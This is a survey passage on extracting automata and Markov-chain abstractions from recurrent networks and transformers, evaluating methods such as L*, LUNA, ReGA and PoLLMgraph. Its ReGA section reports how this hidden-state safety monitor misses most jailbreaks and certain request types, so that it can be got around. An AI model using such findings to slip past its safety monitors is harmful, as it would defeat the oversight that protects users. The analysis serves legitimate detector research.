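Running the network on a string answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are probably intractable to answer exactly, so Weiss and colleagues approximate them. They build a second automaton by dividing the space of recurrent states into regions, and compare this automaton with the DFA that L* proposes. The whole space starts as one region.

The comparison checks short strings first. It starts at the network's initial state, applies the update function once for each symbol, and records which region each new vector falls in and which state the proposed DFA reaches on the same string. If the network and the DFA classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample.

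The other kind of conflict arises when two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to the same region but to different states of the DFA. Because the DFA is minimal, it accepts one of $w_1s$ and $w_2s$ and rejects the other for some continuation $s$. The program runs $w_1s$ and $w_2s$ through the network. If the network classifies either string differently from the DFA, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the region was too coarse, and the program trains a small classifier to split it in two.

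Membership queries don't need the recurrent state, but the equivalence check uses it in two ways. It extends a string by one symbol using only the current state vector, and it explores each region only from the first vector it reaches there, assuming that the network treats any continuation the same way from every vector in the region. When that assumption fails in a recurrent network, splitting the region can fix this. If the network treats $w_1s$ and $w_2s$ differently, the vectors after $w_1$ and $w_2$ must differ, so the classifier has two distinct vectors to separate.

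With a transformer, an analyst can get the next vector by rerunning the network on the longer string, which only takes more time. The repair, which splits a region to resolve a conflict between two vectors, is harder to replace. In the one-layer decoder described earlier, $ab$ and $bb$ had the same last hidden state and could still lead to different outputs after a $c$, and splitting a region cannot separate identical vectors.

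The method's one guarantee, that a concrete input justifies each state of the DFA, still holds for transformers. L* creates a new state only when query results require one, and the program checks every counterexample by running the network, whatever its architecture. The search for counterexamples is weaker on a transformer, though, so extraction is more likely to stop too soon with a DFA that is too small.

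Stopping too soon was already a risk with recurrent networks. To reduce it, Weiss and colleagues supplied one accepted and one rejected string at the start. They also made the first split aggressive, cutting the space along the 10 dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most to give up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ regions.

The method has worked well on recurrent networks. Weiss and colleagues trained a separate network on each of the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small languages over the symbols 0 and 1. Each network had 100 values in its hidden state, and the method recovered the correct DFA from each in under two seconds. In another experiment, with 54 randomly generated DFAs, it recovered the exact target 36 times.

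They also trained networks on balanced parentheses mixed with letters, an alphabet of 28 symbols. That language isn't regular, but the extracted DFAs were correct up to a nesting depth of 8. When they looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the DFAs were correct only up to depths of 2 and 3.

The largest alphabet tested had 38 symbols, for simple email addresses. An LSTM had classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, yet within seconds the search found that it accepted the invalid address "25.net". The extraction then failed, as the DFA that L* proposed after 178 seconds had 134 states and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. L* cannot tolerate noise, so it keeps adding states to account for a network's mistakes. This is a problem for transformers, whose mistakes on such languages tend to increase as strings get longer.

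### A recurrent surrogate for a transformer

Transformers have no recurrent state, so Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a recurrent network as a surrogate for an encoder-only transformer. The surrogate learns to imitate the transformer's yes-or-no answers and its final vector for [CLS], the marker that the classifier reads. The researchers then ran the method of Weiss and colleagues on the surrogate.

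They measured how often the extracted DFA and the original transformer gave the same answer:

| Language | Accepted strings | Agreement of DFA and transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | only 1s | 1.0000 |
| Tomita 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 1.0000 |
| Tomita 3 | no odd run of 1s before an odd run of 0s | 0.9731 |
| Tomita 4 | no three 0s in a row | 1.0000 |
| Tomita 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 0.7569 |
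| Tomita 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 1.0000 |
| Divisibility by 3 | a count or number divisible by 3 | 0.6911 |

The four languages with perfect scores are all star-free, which means that recognising them takes no counting modulo any number. The other three do need such counting, and one would expect trouble with them because parity is hard for transformers. Some of the extracted DFAs also had about 30 states when fewer than 10 would be enough.

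An agreement rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. About a quarter of random strings belong to Tomita 5, because about half have even length and half of those qualify. If the test strings were random and the transformer had learned the language, a DFA that rejected everything would score about 0.75. For divisibility by 3, the same DFA would score about 0.67. The two low scores in the table are barely higher than these baselines.

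The perfect scores have a similar weakness. Tomita 1 accepts only strings made entirely of 1s, and only about one in a million random strings of length 20 is like that, so a DFA that rejected everything would look perfect on random strings of that length. The scores are much stronger evidence if the test set contained many accepted strings.

The strangest result is for parity. The surrogate agreed with the transformer on only 49.94% of the strings, about the rate expected by chance, yet the DFA extracted from that surrogate agreed with the transformer on 99.63%. If both figures come from the same strings, the DFA must disagree with the surrogate it was extracted from on at least 49.7% of them.

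A transformer that has failed to learn parity may classify almost every string the same way, which would explain these figures. L* can easily stop at a single-state DFA, which gives every string the same answer, and if that answer matches the transformer's usual one, the two agree almost perfectly. A surrogate that accepts half the strings and rejects the other half would agree with such a transformer half the time. However, a constant answer should have been the easiest thing for the surrogate to learn.

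It's also possible that the transformer did learn parity at the tested lengths, but the surrogate copied it only on short strings. L* mostly queries short strings, so it would have found the two-state parity DFA, which matched the transformer on longer strings where the surrogate failed. The share of strings the transformer accepts would distinguish the two explanations, since it would be close to 0 or 1 under the earlier explanation and close to one half under this one. Either way, the surrogate did not reproduce the transformer's behaviour on the test strings, so 0.9963 isn't evidence that the method works.

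*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) raises a more general objection to surrogates. The states of the extracted DFA correspond to regions in the surrogate's state space, so they do not show how the transformer organises its own vectors.

This rules out the DFA as an account of the transformer's internals. It can still describe the transformer's behaviour, because anyone can compare the two on any number of strings. But the guarantee that each of its states has a concrete input that justifies it now holds only for the surrogate. A partial remedy would be to send all membership queries to the transformer and use the surrogate only to search for counterexamples.

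There is some reason to suspect that the surrogate adds structure of its own. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a small recurrent network on all parity strings up to length 10 and extracted an automaton from it throughout training. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate branch for every string. Then its states merged until it was finite and equivalent to the two-state parity machine. From then on the network was right at every length they tested, up to 10,000.

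They attribute the merging to continuity. When two strings have nearby vectors and should get the same output, training can often correct an error most quickly by moving one vector towards the other. All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged in their network belonged to strings that require the same outputs after every continuation.

In a one-layer transformer, van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging of hidden states, although the attention matrices showed a similar pattern. The transformer learned modular subtraction rather than parity, so the difference may be partly due to the task. But if recurrent networks tend to form automata spontaneously and transformers don't, a recurrent surrogate may make the behaviour the analyst wants to examine look more regular than it is.

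### Working on the transformer directly

Adriaensen and Maene dropped the surrogate and applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the transformer itself. They used the vector that the last linear map turns into the output as the state, and treated the transformer as computing this state from the whole string at once.

The extracted automata are Moore machines, which have an output at each state. A DFA is a Moore machine whose only outputs are accept and reject. With more outputs, the same method covers other training tasks, such as predicting which symbols may come next. L* needs little change, because the cells of the observation table hold outputs instead of yes or no.

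Adriaensen and Maene argue that a surrogate is redundant because a transformer has to simulate a state to recognise a regular language. Whether it does so in its final vector depends on what it was trained to output. In the example with the number of $a$'s divisible by 3, both $a$ and $aa$ should be rejected. A transformer trained only to accept or reject could give them the same final vector and still classify $aaa$ correctly, because it attends to the individual symbols again when the string grows. Splitting regions could then never separate the two strings.

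Their main experiments avoid this problem by training the transformers to output the automaton's current state at every position. Wherever the output is correct, the state can therefore be computed from the final vector.

The transformers were tiny, with one layer and vectors of length 16. Adriaensen and Maene trained them on 10,000 strings of length 32, tested them on 1,000 strings of length 100, and repeated each experiment three times. They limited the extraction to 30 seconds and supplied all strings of length three as starting examples. In the table, accuracy and agreement refer to the last ten positions of the test strings. The fourth column gives the average length up to which the transformer made no mistake, with a maximum of 101.

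| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Agreement of machine and transformer | Correct length | Target machine extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (starts with 1) | 0.650 | 0.650 | 59.3 | 2 of 3 |
| Ones (only 1s) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 101.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid, 2 squares | 1.000 | 1.000 | 101.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid, 3 squares | 0.950 | 0.950 | 77.1 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets to depth 1 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 88.1 | 3 of 3 |
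| Brackets to depth 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 45.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 0.458 | 0.496 | 17.1 | 2 of 3 |

In the grid languages, the two symbols move a marker left and right along a row of squares, and the marker stays where it is if a move would take it past either end. The transformer for brackets nested to depth 2 made its first mistake after 45 symbols on average but made none in the last ten positions. Most strings have probably broken the bracket rules before those positions, after which the right answer never changes.

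The second and third columns are identical for most languages because, as the last column shows, the extracted machine is exactly the target. Such a machine disagrees with the transformer wherever the transformer makes a mistake and nowhere else, so its agreement with the transformer equals the transformer's accuracy.

The authors conclude that the method finds the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. The table supports this, but the method also returned the target machine when the transformer had not learned the language. In two of the three runs on parity, it returned the two-state parity machine even though the network did no better than guessing on inputs of length 100. Those runs took 0.24 and 0.12 seconds, about as long as runs on the easy languages. Someone who didn't already know the target could not have told from the extraction that the transformer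 had failed to learn it.

The equivalence check explains this. It works through short strings and explores each region only once. With 1,024 regions and two symbols, it tests at most about 2,000 strings before accepting the machine as equivalent to the network. The transformers were usually right about parity for about the first 17 symbols, and the check never reached the lengths at which they failed. The extracted machine is a fair description of the network's behavior on short strings, and the claim of equivalence would be accurate if it included the maximum length tested. In the third run on parity, the check found conflicts, but the extraction ran out of time with a large machine that matched the transformer only slightly better than the target did.

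The method was most useful in a second experiment, in which Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language. Measured against the target, the transformer for Ones had an accuracy of 0.000 and the one for First had 0.417. These scores show only that something is wrong, while the extracted machines show what the transformers learned instead. The machines agreed perfectly with both transformers and were the target machines without the garbage state, which a machine enters once a string has broken the rules and can never leave. No accepted string visits that state, so the training data contained no trace of it.

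The method had limits even at this scale. For transformers trained the same way on brackets nested to depth 2, all three extractions ran out of time, and the resulting machines agreed with the transformers on only 62.1% of positions.

Another option is to avoid using vectors. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) treats the network as a black box and looks for counterexamples by testing. This work predates both ports and won TAYSIR, an online competition on extracting simpler models from trained networks (Eyraud and colleagues, 2023). A black-box method doesn't depend on the architecture, so it can be applied to transformers without loss. Its weakness is that tests can easily miss rare strings that matter, as Weiss and colleagues found with random sampling on parentheses. But testers can include strings of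 any length, which would have exposed the failure on parity at once.

### Probabilities instead of yes and no

Language models give next-token probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting strings, so the matching automaton is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), in which each state has a probability for every next symbol. One could learn a PDFA with L* by filling the algorithm's table with the network's probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers.

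*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019), by the same three researchers who used L* on recurrent networks, explains why this fails. A recurrent network can reach unboundedly many states, and nearly every one gives slightly different probabilities. No two rows would match, so L* would create new states forever. The paper solves this by treating two probabilities as equal if they differ by at most a tolerance $t$.

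Comparing probabilities within a tolerance makes learning possible but complicates the idea of a state. With a tolerance of 0.1, a probability of 0.50 counts as equal to 0.58, and 0.58 as equal to 0.66, but 0.50 and 0.66 differ by too much. Because equality no longer carries over from one pair to the next, the rows don't fall into clean groups, and the learner has to choose how to divide them into states. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) studies the algebra behind this choice and compares learning from such similarities with learning from true equivalences. The tolerance also changes the guarantee on the learned automaton, because errors within the tolerance at each of 100 steps can add up to a very different probability for the whole string.

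Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, present an algorithm that queries a network only for the probabilities of whole strings and works out the next-symbol probabilities from the answers. They tested it successfully on a public set of trained networks. None of these methods needs access to a recurrent state to make its queries, so in principle they all apply to transformers.

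Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, go further and try to derive an automaton from the attention formula itself. Their target is a weighted automaton, which multiplies the weights of the transitions along each path and adds up the results for all paths that read the string. First they turn a one-layer decoder into a recurrent network. For a fixed query $q$, the two sums in the attention formula can be computed one position at a time:

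$$N_i = N_{i-1} + e^{q \cdot k_i} v_i, \qquad Z_i = Z_{i-1} + e^{q \cdot k_i}$$

The attention output at the end is $N_n / Z_n$. (As printed, their update already produces the average, so the division at the end is one too many, but leaving it out repairs the construction.)

The difficulty is that $q$ comes from the last position, which a network reading from left to right hasn't reached yet. With a single layer and no position vectors, the query depends only on the last symbol, so one could keep a separate pair of sums for each symbol in the alphabet. In a second layer, the query depends on the whole preceding text, so no finite list covers all possible queries.

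The next step fills in a table much like the observation table in L*, with the network's numerical outputs as entries. The rows and columns are labelled by all strings up to a length $\theta$. If the full, infinite table has finite rank $d$, a weighted automaton with $d$ states computes the network's function exactly. Otherwise the procedure uses an approximation of a chosen rank.

Even a very simple attention network may have no exactly equivalent weighted automaton. One attention layer with equal weights can compute the share of $a$'s in a string, which for the strings $a$, $ab$, $abb$, $abbb$ is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on. No weighted automaton with finitely many states can produce this sequence.

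This procedure needs many more queries than L* because it queries every entry, while L* makes only the queries its current table requires. With two symbols and $\theta = 5$, there are 63 strings and 3,969 entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $\theta = 2$, there are about 2.5 billion strings and $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries.

### Beyond two symbols

Both ports to transformers used toy languages, and all of Adriaensen and Maene's had just two symbols. The size of the alphabet matters even for L*, because it has to determine where every state leads on every symbol. With ten states and the roughly 50,000 tokens of the language model GPT-2, its table needs about half a million rows before L* can propose an automaton. A language model's exact automaton, if it has one, can also be far too large to write down.

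*Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) applies automaton learning to GPT-2 by studying text generation under constraints, which give many tokens a probability of zero. It changes the rule for merging states so that the learned PDFA contains no transitions of probability zero, and adapts the learning algorithm to match. Constraints also keep the table smaller when they leave only a few tokens to query. The resulting automaton describes GPT-2 together with the constraint, which is a much smaller system than GPT-2 generating text freely.

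A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. The same word can often be cut up in several ways, and a language model may assign a different probability to each. An automaton over tokens can therefore look quite different from one over letters, even for the same text.

The best results on real-language data still come from recurrent networks. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extract transducers, automata that write an output as they read an input. One of their tasks is inflection, such as turning "run" plus the tags for third person singular into "runs". They train a simple recurrent network, cluster its hidden states, and split any cluster that leads to conflicting transitions, much as Weiss and colleagues do.

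The transducers extracted for Tajik inflection got 93.8% of unseen words right, the same as a handwritten one. For Tagalog, they got 38.3% right, compared with 77.8% for the handwritten one. The transducers did worse at converting spelling to pronunciation, with scores from 5.7% for Korean to 59.8% for Romanian. One reason is that the right output often depends on letters the network hasn't read yet, as the sound of "c" in "cat" and "cent" depends on the next letter. The extracted transducers were also harder to read. The one for Cebuano inflection had 280 states, while the handwritten one had 30.

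Ginn and colleagues chose the simplest recurrent network because even an LSTM makes extraction harder. They describe attempts to extract automata from transformers as a mixed success, and mention using transformers only as a possible way to take in the letters to the right of the current one.

Automata may be the wrong target for transformers. Three years after their work on recurrent networks, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav wrote in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) that transformers have no familiar counterpart of the kind that recurrent networks have in finite-state machines. They proposed RASP, a small programming language whose basic operations mirror attention and the feed-forward part, to fill that role. RASP programs process whole sequences at once, so they don't need a state that carries over from one symbol to the next.

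*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports extracting simple RASP programs from trained transformers. It often found them in networks that also worked on strings longer than those in training. Each of these networks had learned a single artificial task, and it is still unknown whether language models contain such programs.

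## Building Markov models from recorded hidden states

L* searches for a machine that produces the same outputs as the network. Trace abstraction only summarises how the network's hidden states change while it processes a set of inputs. In 2018, software engineers built the version that led to today's work on language models. They designed it to test speech recognisers based on recurrent networks, and adapting it to transformers took surprisingly few changes.

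### The method for recurrent networks

Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, wanted a measure like neuron coverage for recurrent networks. Neuron coverage already existed for image classifiers, which have a fixed set of layers. To use it on a recurrent network, one has to treat every time step as a separate layer, so the number of layers changes with the length of the input. Du and colleagues worked with the recurrent state instead:

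1. Run the network on training data and record its recurrent state after every time step. Each input gives one trace.
2. Reduce the vectors to $k$ dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the recorded vectors vary most and drops the others.
3. Divide the range of each remaining dimension into $m$ equal intervals. This gives $m^k$ cells, and each cell that the training data visits becomes an abstract state.
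4. Count how often the traces move from each abstract state to every other, and turn the counts into probabilities.

In its last step, *DeepCruiser* keeps separate probabilities for different kinds of input. The result is a Markov decision process, a Markov chain whose probabilities also depend on a choice made at each step, which here is the kind of input. The following year, *DeepStellar*, by Du, Xie and colleagues, dropped this dependence on input and used a plain discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC).

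For a toy example, suppose PCA leaves one dimension with values from 0 to 3. Three intervals give the abstract states A (0 to 1), B (1 to 2) and C (2 to 3). A trace with the values 0.2, 0.7, 1.4 and 2.6 becomes AABC. Suppose the other two recorded traces are ABBCC and ABAB. Together they contain ten moves, shown here with the counts in brackets:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 (1) | 0.8 (4) | 0 |
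| B | 0.25 (1) | 0.25 (1) | 0.5 (2) |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 (1) |

Du and colleagues define coverage on this model. Let $\hat{S}_M$ and $\hat{\delta}_M$ be the states and transitions that the training data visited, and $\hat{S}_T$ and $\hat{\delta}_T$ those that the tests visited. Basic state coverage and basic transition coverage are

$$\frac{|\hat{S}_T \cap \hat{S}_M|}{|\hat{S}_M|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|\hat{\delta}_T \cap \hat{\delta}_M|}{|\hat{\delta}_M|}$$

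A test with the trace ABCC visits all three states, so its state coverage is 100%. It uses three of the six recorded transitions, so its transition coverage is 50%. A test that reached the value 3.4 would land outside all three cells and add nothing to either figure. Boundary coverage accounts for such cases by measuring the share of cells within $k$ steps of the visited region that the tests reach, on the theory that unfamiliar states may reveal faults.

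Du and colleagues call the model an over-approximation of the observed traces, meaning that it allows all of them and more. The toy chain allows ABCC, with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.4$, although no recorded trace took that path. But it gives a move from C to A zero probability only because nobody recorded one, and the network may well make that move on a new input. (The exact chain over strings has no such gaps, because its table has a row for every string.) A chain built from traces therefore guarantees nothing about the network, and even if a model checker computes an exact probability on it, that probability describes only the recorded behaviour.

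The main experiment in DeepCruiser used DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser whose recurrent state contains 2,048 numbers. Du and colleagues reduced this state to three dimensions and divided the resulting space into cells, using several grid sizes. With 10 intervals per dimension, the training data visited 553 of the 1,000 cells, and with 100 intervals it visited 263,106 of a million. A starting set of 100 recordings covered 26.1% of the visited cells on the coarsest grid but only 5.5% on the finest. Twelve hours of automatic test generation raised these figures to 43.2% and 28.4%. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the grid size.

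To test whether coverage is related to faults, Du and colleagues took 100 recordings that DeepSpeech transcribed perfectly and made 10,000 altered versions, for example by adding noise or changing the speed. The less an altered recording's states overlapped with the original's, the more transcription errors it tended to have. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a stronger distortion could both change the states and make the words harder to recognise. Du and colleagues tested only basic state coverage and left the measures based on transitions for later.

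DeepStellar provides a better comparison. Du and colleagues searched for adversarial inputs, which are inputs changed slightly so that the network makes a mistake. They report that guiding the search by coverage produced three times more of them than random testing, and hundreds of times more than treating each time step as a layer. They also used the overlap between traces to detect adversarial inputs, catching 97% for image classifiers and 89% for speech recognisers.

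Later tools for recurrent networks include testRNN, which also uses coverage to guide testing, and *DeepCover* (2024), which uses extracted state machines to measure coverage and to predict errors while the network runs.

### LUNA: the same steps on a language model

A transformer has no recurrent state to record, so Song and colleagues built LUNA on the outputs of the decoder blocks, the repeated layers of a decoder-only model. In Llama-7b, the 32 blocks each output 4,096 numbers per token, or 131,072 in total. The remaining steps are much the same as in DeepStellar, with more options. The analyst can define abstract states with a grid or with clustering, which creates states only where there are vectors. With a grid, an abstract state can cover two or three consecutive steps instead of one. The final model can be a DTMC or a hidden Markov model (HMM) whose visible symbols are the abstract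 states.

LUNA also attaches a quality score to the chain, and the kind of score depends on the task. To detect false answers, it labels every hidden state in an answer with the truthfulness of the whole answer, and gives each abstract state the average label of its members. In the toy example, suppose AABC and ABBCC came from true answers and ABAB from a false one. Then A and B each score 0.6, because three of the five visits to each came from true answers, and C scores 1. A new answer gets the average score of its states, so ABCC scores 0.8.

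The reversed trace, CCBA, would also score 0.8, even though the chain gives a move from C to B a probability of zero. LUNA's score for false answers therefore uses only the clusters, not the transitions between them.

The score for unusual inputs is the average probability of the transitions in a trace. This assumes that an input unlike the training data will cause rare transitions. The trace ABCC scores about 0.77, and ABCA about 0.43.

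Song and colleagues tested 180 combinations of settings on three language models and seven datasets, looking for three kinds of abnormal behaviour:

- Out-of-distribution inputs were sentences from film reviews rewritten in another style, such as Shakespeare's.
- Adversarial inputs had words changed in order to mislead the model.
- Hallucinations, meaning false or faulty outputs, included wrong answers to questions, code that failed its tests, and poor summaries of code.

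They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For each setting, they also tested whether transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal examples. The AUC figures below include only the settings where the difference was significant.

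| Task | Model | Settings that passed | Mean AUC | Lowest to highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed style | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.55 | 0.50–0.65 |
| Changed style | Llama2-7b | 50% | 0.63 | 0.50–0.85 |
| Adversarial inputs | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.59 | 0.50–0.83 |
| Adversarial inputs | Llama2-7b | 51% | 0.62 | 0.50–0.80 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Alpaca-7b | 20% | 0.67 | 0.55–0.71 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Llama2-7b | 33% | 0.64 | 0.52–0.69 |
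| Faulty code (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13b | 64% | 0.69 | 0.52–0.90 |
| Faulty code (MBPP) | CodeLlama-13b | 49% | 0.67 | 0.54–0.73 |
| Poor summaries (CodeSearchNet) | CodeLlama-13b | 36% | 0.66 | 0.53–0.70 |
| Poor summaries (TL-CodeSum) | CodeLlama-13b | 35% | 0.70 | 0.62–0.74 |

The 83% that Song and colleagues highlight for adversarial inputs is the best AUC any setting reached on Alpaca, where the average was 0.59. The 0.90 for HumanEval is also a maximum, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so trying many settings could easily produce one high score by luck. A typical setting does better than chance, but not by enough to rely on.

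Users of such a detector need to pick a good setting in advance. Song and colleagues recommend measuring properties of the chain that tend to accompany a high AUC, such as how precisely each abstract state's score matches the labels of its members. The settings picked this way had the highest AUC on the four coding tasks. However, Song and colleagues chose the properties by looking at the AUC on those same tasks, so it's unclear how well this would work on a new one.

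The setting that produced the 83% is also odd because its grid over ten dimensions had more than 100 billion cells, far more than the number of tokens in the dataset's 11,484 inputs. Most of the visited cells probably contained very few vectors, so many moves would have a probability near one if they appeared in the training data and zero otherwise. Such a chain is mostly a record of which moves have occurred before. It may be a good way to detect unusual inputs, but it isn't a simplified model of the network.

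### ReGA: keeping only the directions linked to safety

Wei, Wu and Sun (2026), in *ReGA*, attribute LUNA's difficulties to its breadth. LUNA is meant to summarise everything in the hidden states, which takes hundreds to millions of abstract states. ReGA, built only to detect harmful content, needs between 8 and 64.

Wei and colleagues use a discrete-time Markov chain rather than an automaton because an automaton's transition table grows with the vocabulary, a problem that also limits L*. With 32 states and 50,000 tokens, the table would have 1.6 million entries, and most of those transitions would never occur in a modest set of examples. A Markov chain with 32 states has 1,024 entries, one for each ordered pair of states.

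If the Markov model leaves out the input tokens, its transition probabilities depend on both how the network behaves and how often certain words follow each other in the data. A rare transition may just mean that the text contained a rare word.

By default, ReGA starts from 512 safe examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and 128 harmful requests from AdvBench. Half of each are prompts alone and half include a response. The method records hidden states from the middle layer and uses PCA to find the eight directions in which they vary most. Wei and colleagues treat these directions as linked to safety, because safety is the main contrast in the data. Clustering then produces 32 abstract states.

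Each abstract state's safety score is the share of its examples that are safe. ReGA estimates transition probabilities from safe text only, so transitions that are rare in safe text lower an input's total score. That total is the sum of the safety scores of the last three states and the probabilities of the transitions between them. If the total is below a threshold, the system refuses the request.

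One ReGA example tracks the last five states for a prompt that asks for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. The trace stays for three steps in state 8, where 92% of examples are safe, and then moves to state 24, where only 12% are. The state scores add up to 3.0 and the transition probabilities to 1.8. The total of 4.8 is below the threshold of 5.34, so ReGA classifies the prompt as unsafe.

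Wei and colleagues tested ReGA on six open models with about 7 billion parameters each. On unseen examples from the same two datasets, the average AUC was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for prompts with responses. Koala scored lowest on prompts, at 0.890, and the other five models were all above 0.98. Results depended much less on the settings than LUNA's did. On Vicuna, changing the number of dimensions and states gave AUCs for prompts between 0.870 and 0.999. The choice of layer mattered more. On Llama 2, detection of harmful prompts was no better than guessing a quarter of the way through the network and almost perfect in the middle.

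Alpaca and AdvBench differ in style and topic as well as safety, so a detector could score well by recognising the dataset. Tests on other datasets reduce this concern. With the threshold that best separated the original examples, ReGA caught 81% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, 85% in JailbreakBench and 93% in a third set. At the same threshold, it accepted at least 95% of the ordinary prompts in each of three other sets.

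ReGA did much worse on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. It caught 35% of them on average, and only 14% in WildJailbreak, the most varied set. Its detection rate also varied by subject. It caught 72% of requests for hate speech but 36% of requests for advice that the model isn't qualified to give. So ReGA mostly detects openly harmful requests, and people can easily get around it in several ways.

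### Do the transitions add anything?

A Markov chain can separate normal from abnormal behaviour without describing the network's computation. If hidden states for harmful prompts lie in a different region from those for safe ones, almost any partition of the space will separate the two. The detector could then work even if the chain's predictions of the next state were completely wrong. Testing whether the transitions help requires comparing the chain with a classifier that sees the same hidden states but no transitions.

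Song and colleagues discuss two earlier methods of this kind but do not test against them, arguing that a direct comparison is difficult because those methods cover fewer tasks. Their own results give some reason to doubt their approach. On TruthfulQA, 80% of the settings for Alpaca and 67% for Llama 2 showed no significant difference in transition probabilities between true and false answers.

Some evidence also favours transitions. Chains that fitted the training data better, as measured by perplexity, tended to detect abnormal behaviour better. For Llama 2, the correlation with AUC was 0.90 on both the changed-style and the adversarial inputs. But the scores for those two tasks consist of transition probabilities, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. For false answers from Alpaca, where the score doesn't use transitions, the correlation was −0.08.

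Wei and colleagues did compare ReGA with a small neural network trained on the same kind of hidden states, and with several other detectors:

| Method | Harmful prompts caught (HarmBench) | Ordinary prompts accepted (Chat 1M) |
|---|---|---|
| ReGA | 81% | 97% |
| Neural classifier on hidden states | 56% | 99% |
| DTMC in the style of LUNA | 21% | 87% |
| Asking the language model to judge | 50% | 64% |
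| Perplexity filter | 4% | 89% |

The ReGA paper attributes the method's lead over the neural classifier to its use of transitions. The results don't establish this, because they come from one threshold per method. The classifier accepted slightly more ordinary prompts than ReGA, and a stricter threshold would have caught more harmful ones, possibly many more. Reporting an AUC for each method would have avoided the dependence on a single threshold. ReGA also combines three states, while the classifier receives a single vector. The classifier is a three-layer network, which may be a poor choice for so few training examples, and a simple linear classifier would be a stronger baseline.

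A second experiment tests the two parts of ReGA's score separately. For prompts, the average AUC was 0.920 for state scores alone, 0.865 for transition scores alone, and 0.975 for their sum. This is the best evidence that transitions help. However, the separate figures are averages over single states and single transitions, while the full score sums several of each. Summing noisy measurements usually improves a detector even when they are all of the same kind, which may explain part of the gain from 0.920 to 0.975. With the Qwen model, single states reached 1.000, and adding transitions lowered this to 0.998.

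The two parts also overlap. Moves into state 24 are rare in safe text largely because state 24 is rare there, so a harmful prompt loses points twice for the same reason. Safe prompts can also cause rare moves. "How to sing a song without drawing attention?" had a lower transition score than the request for an exploit script (1.5 against 1.8), and ReGA accepted it only because its states scored well. For a disguised request about human trafficking, however, the transition score was just 1.0 and helped push the total below the threshold.

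*PoLLMgraph* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the ideal comparison. It looks for hallucinations in the answers of four 13-billion-parameter models, and gives its own methods and rival hidden-state methods the same labelled examples. Its Markov chain has one set of transition probabilities for true answers and another for hallucinated ones. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a new answer is hallucinated, based on how likely each set makes its trace. The paper also tests an HMM. The table gives the range of AUCs over the four models, and its first row is an earlier hidden-state method without a chain.

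| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Internal State | 0.64–0.67 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Markov chain on a grid | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.69 |
| Markov chain on clusters | 0.71–0.73 | 0.62–0.68 |
| HMM on a grid | 0.84–0.87 | 0.71–0.75 |
| HMM on clusters | 0.83–0.88 | 0.71–0.74 |

The Markov chain over clusters of hidden states beat the older method by 0.05 to 0.09 on TruthfulQA and performed about the same on HaluEval. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier methods typically use the hidden state of a single token, while theirs uses the whole trace. The small lead on TruthfulQA could therefore come from the order of the states or just from using more tokens.

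The HMM did far better, and it seems at first to be strong evidence for modelling transitions. But to score an answer, Zhu and colleagues simplify the formula by replacing $\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, y)$ with $\Pr(s_t \mid y)$, where $s_t$ is the HMM's hidden state at token $t$ and $y$ says whether the answer is hallucinated. This removes the previous state. If $o_t$ is the abstract state at token $t$, the probability of a trace then becomes

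$$\Pr(o_{1:n} \mid y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{s} \Pr(s \mid y)\,\Pr(o_t \mid s)$$

The score is a product of one factor per token, so shuffling the trace would not change it. The most successful method in the table therefore ignores the order of the states when it scores an answer, and the plain chain, which takes order into account, does worse. Order still matters indirectly, because the HMM's transitions influence which hidden states it learns. The plain chain may also suffer from a lack of data, since Zhu and colleagues used fewer than 100 labelled examples, very few for estimating a table of transitions.

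These results suggest that most of the benefit comes from grouping hidden states and combining evidence from many tokens. Transitions between states may also help, but none of the comparisons isolates their effect. A simple test would be to shuffle the order of the abstract states within each trace, refit the chain and measure how far the AUC falls.

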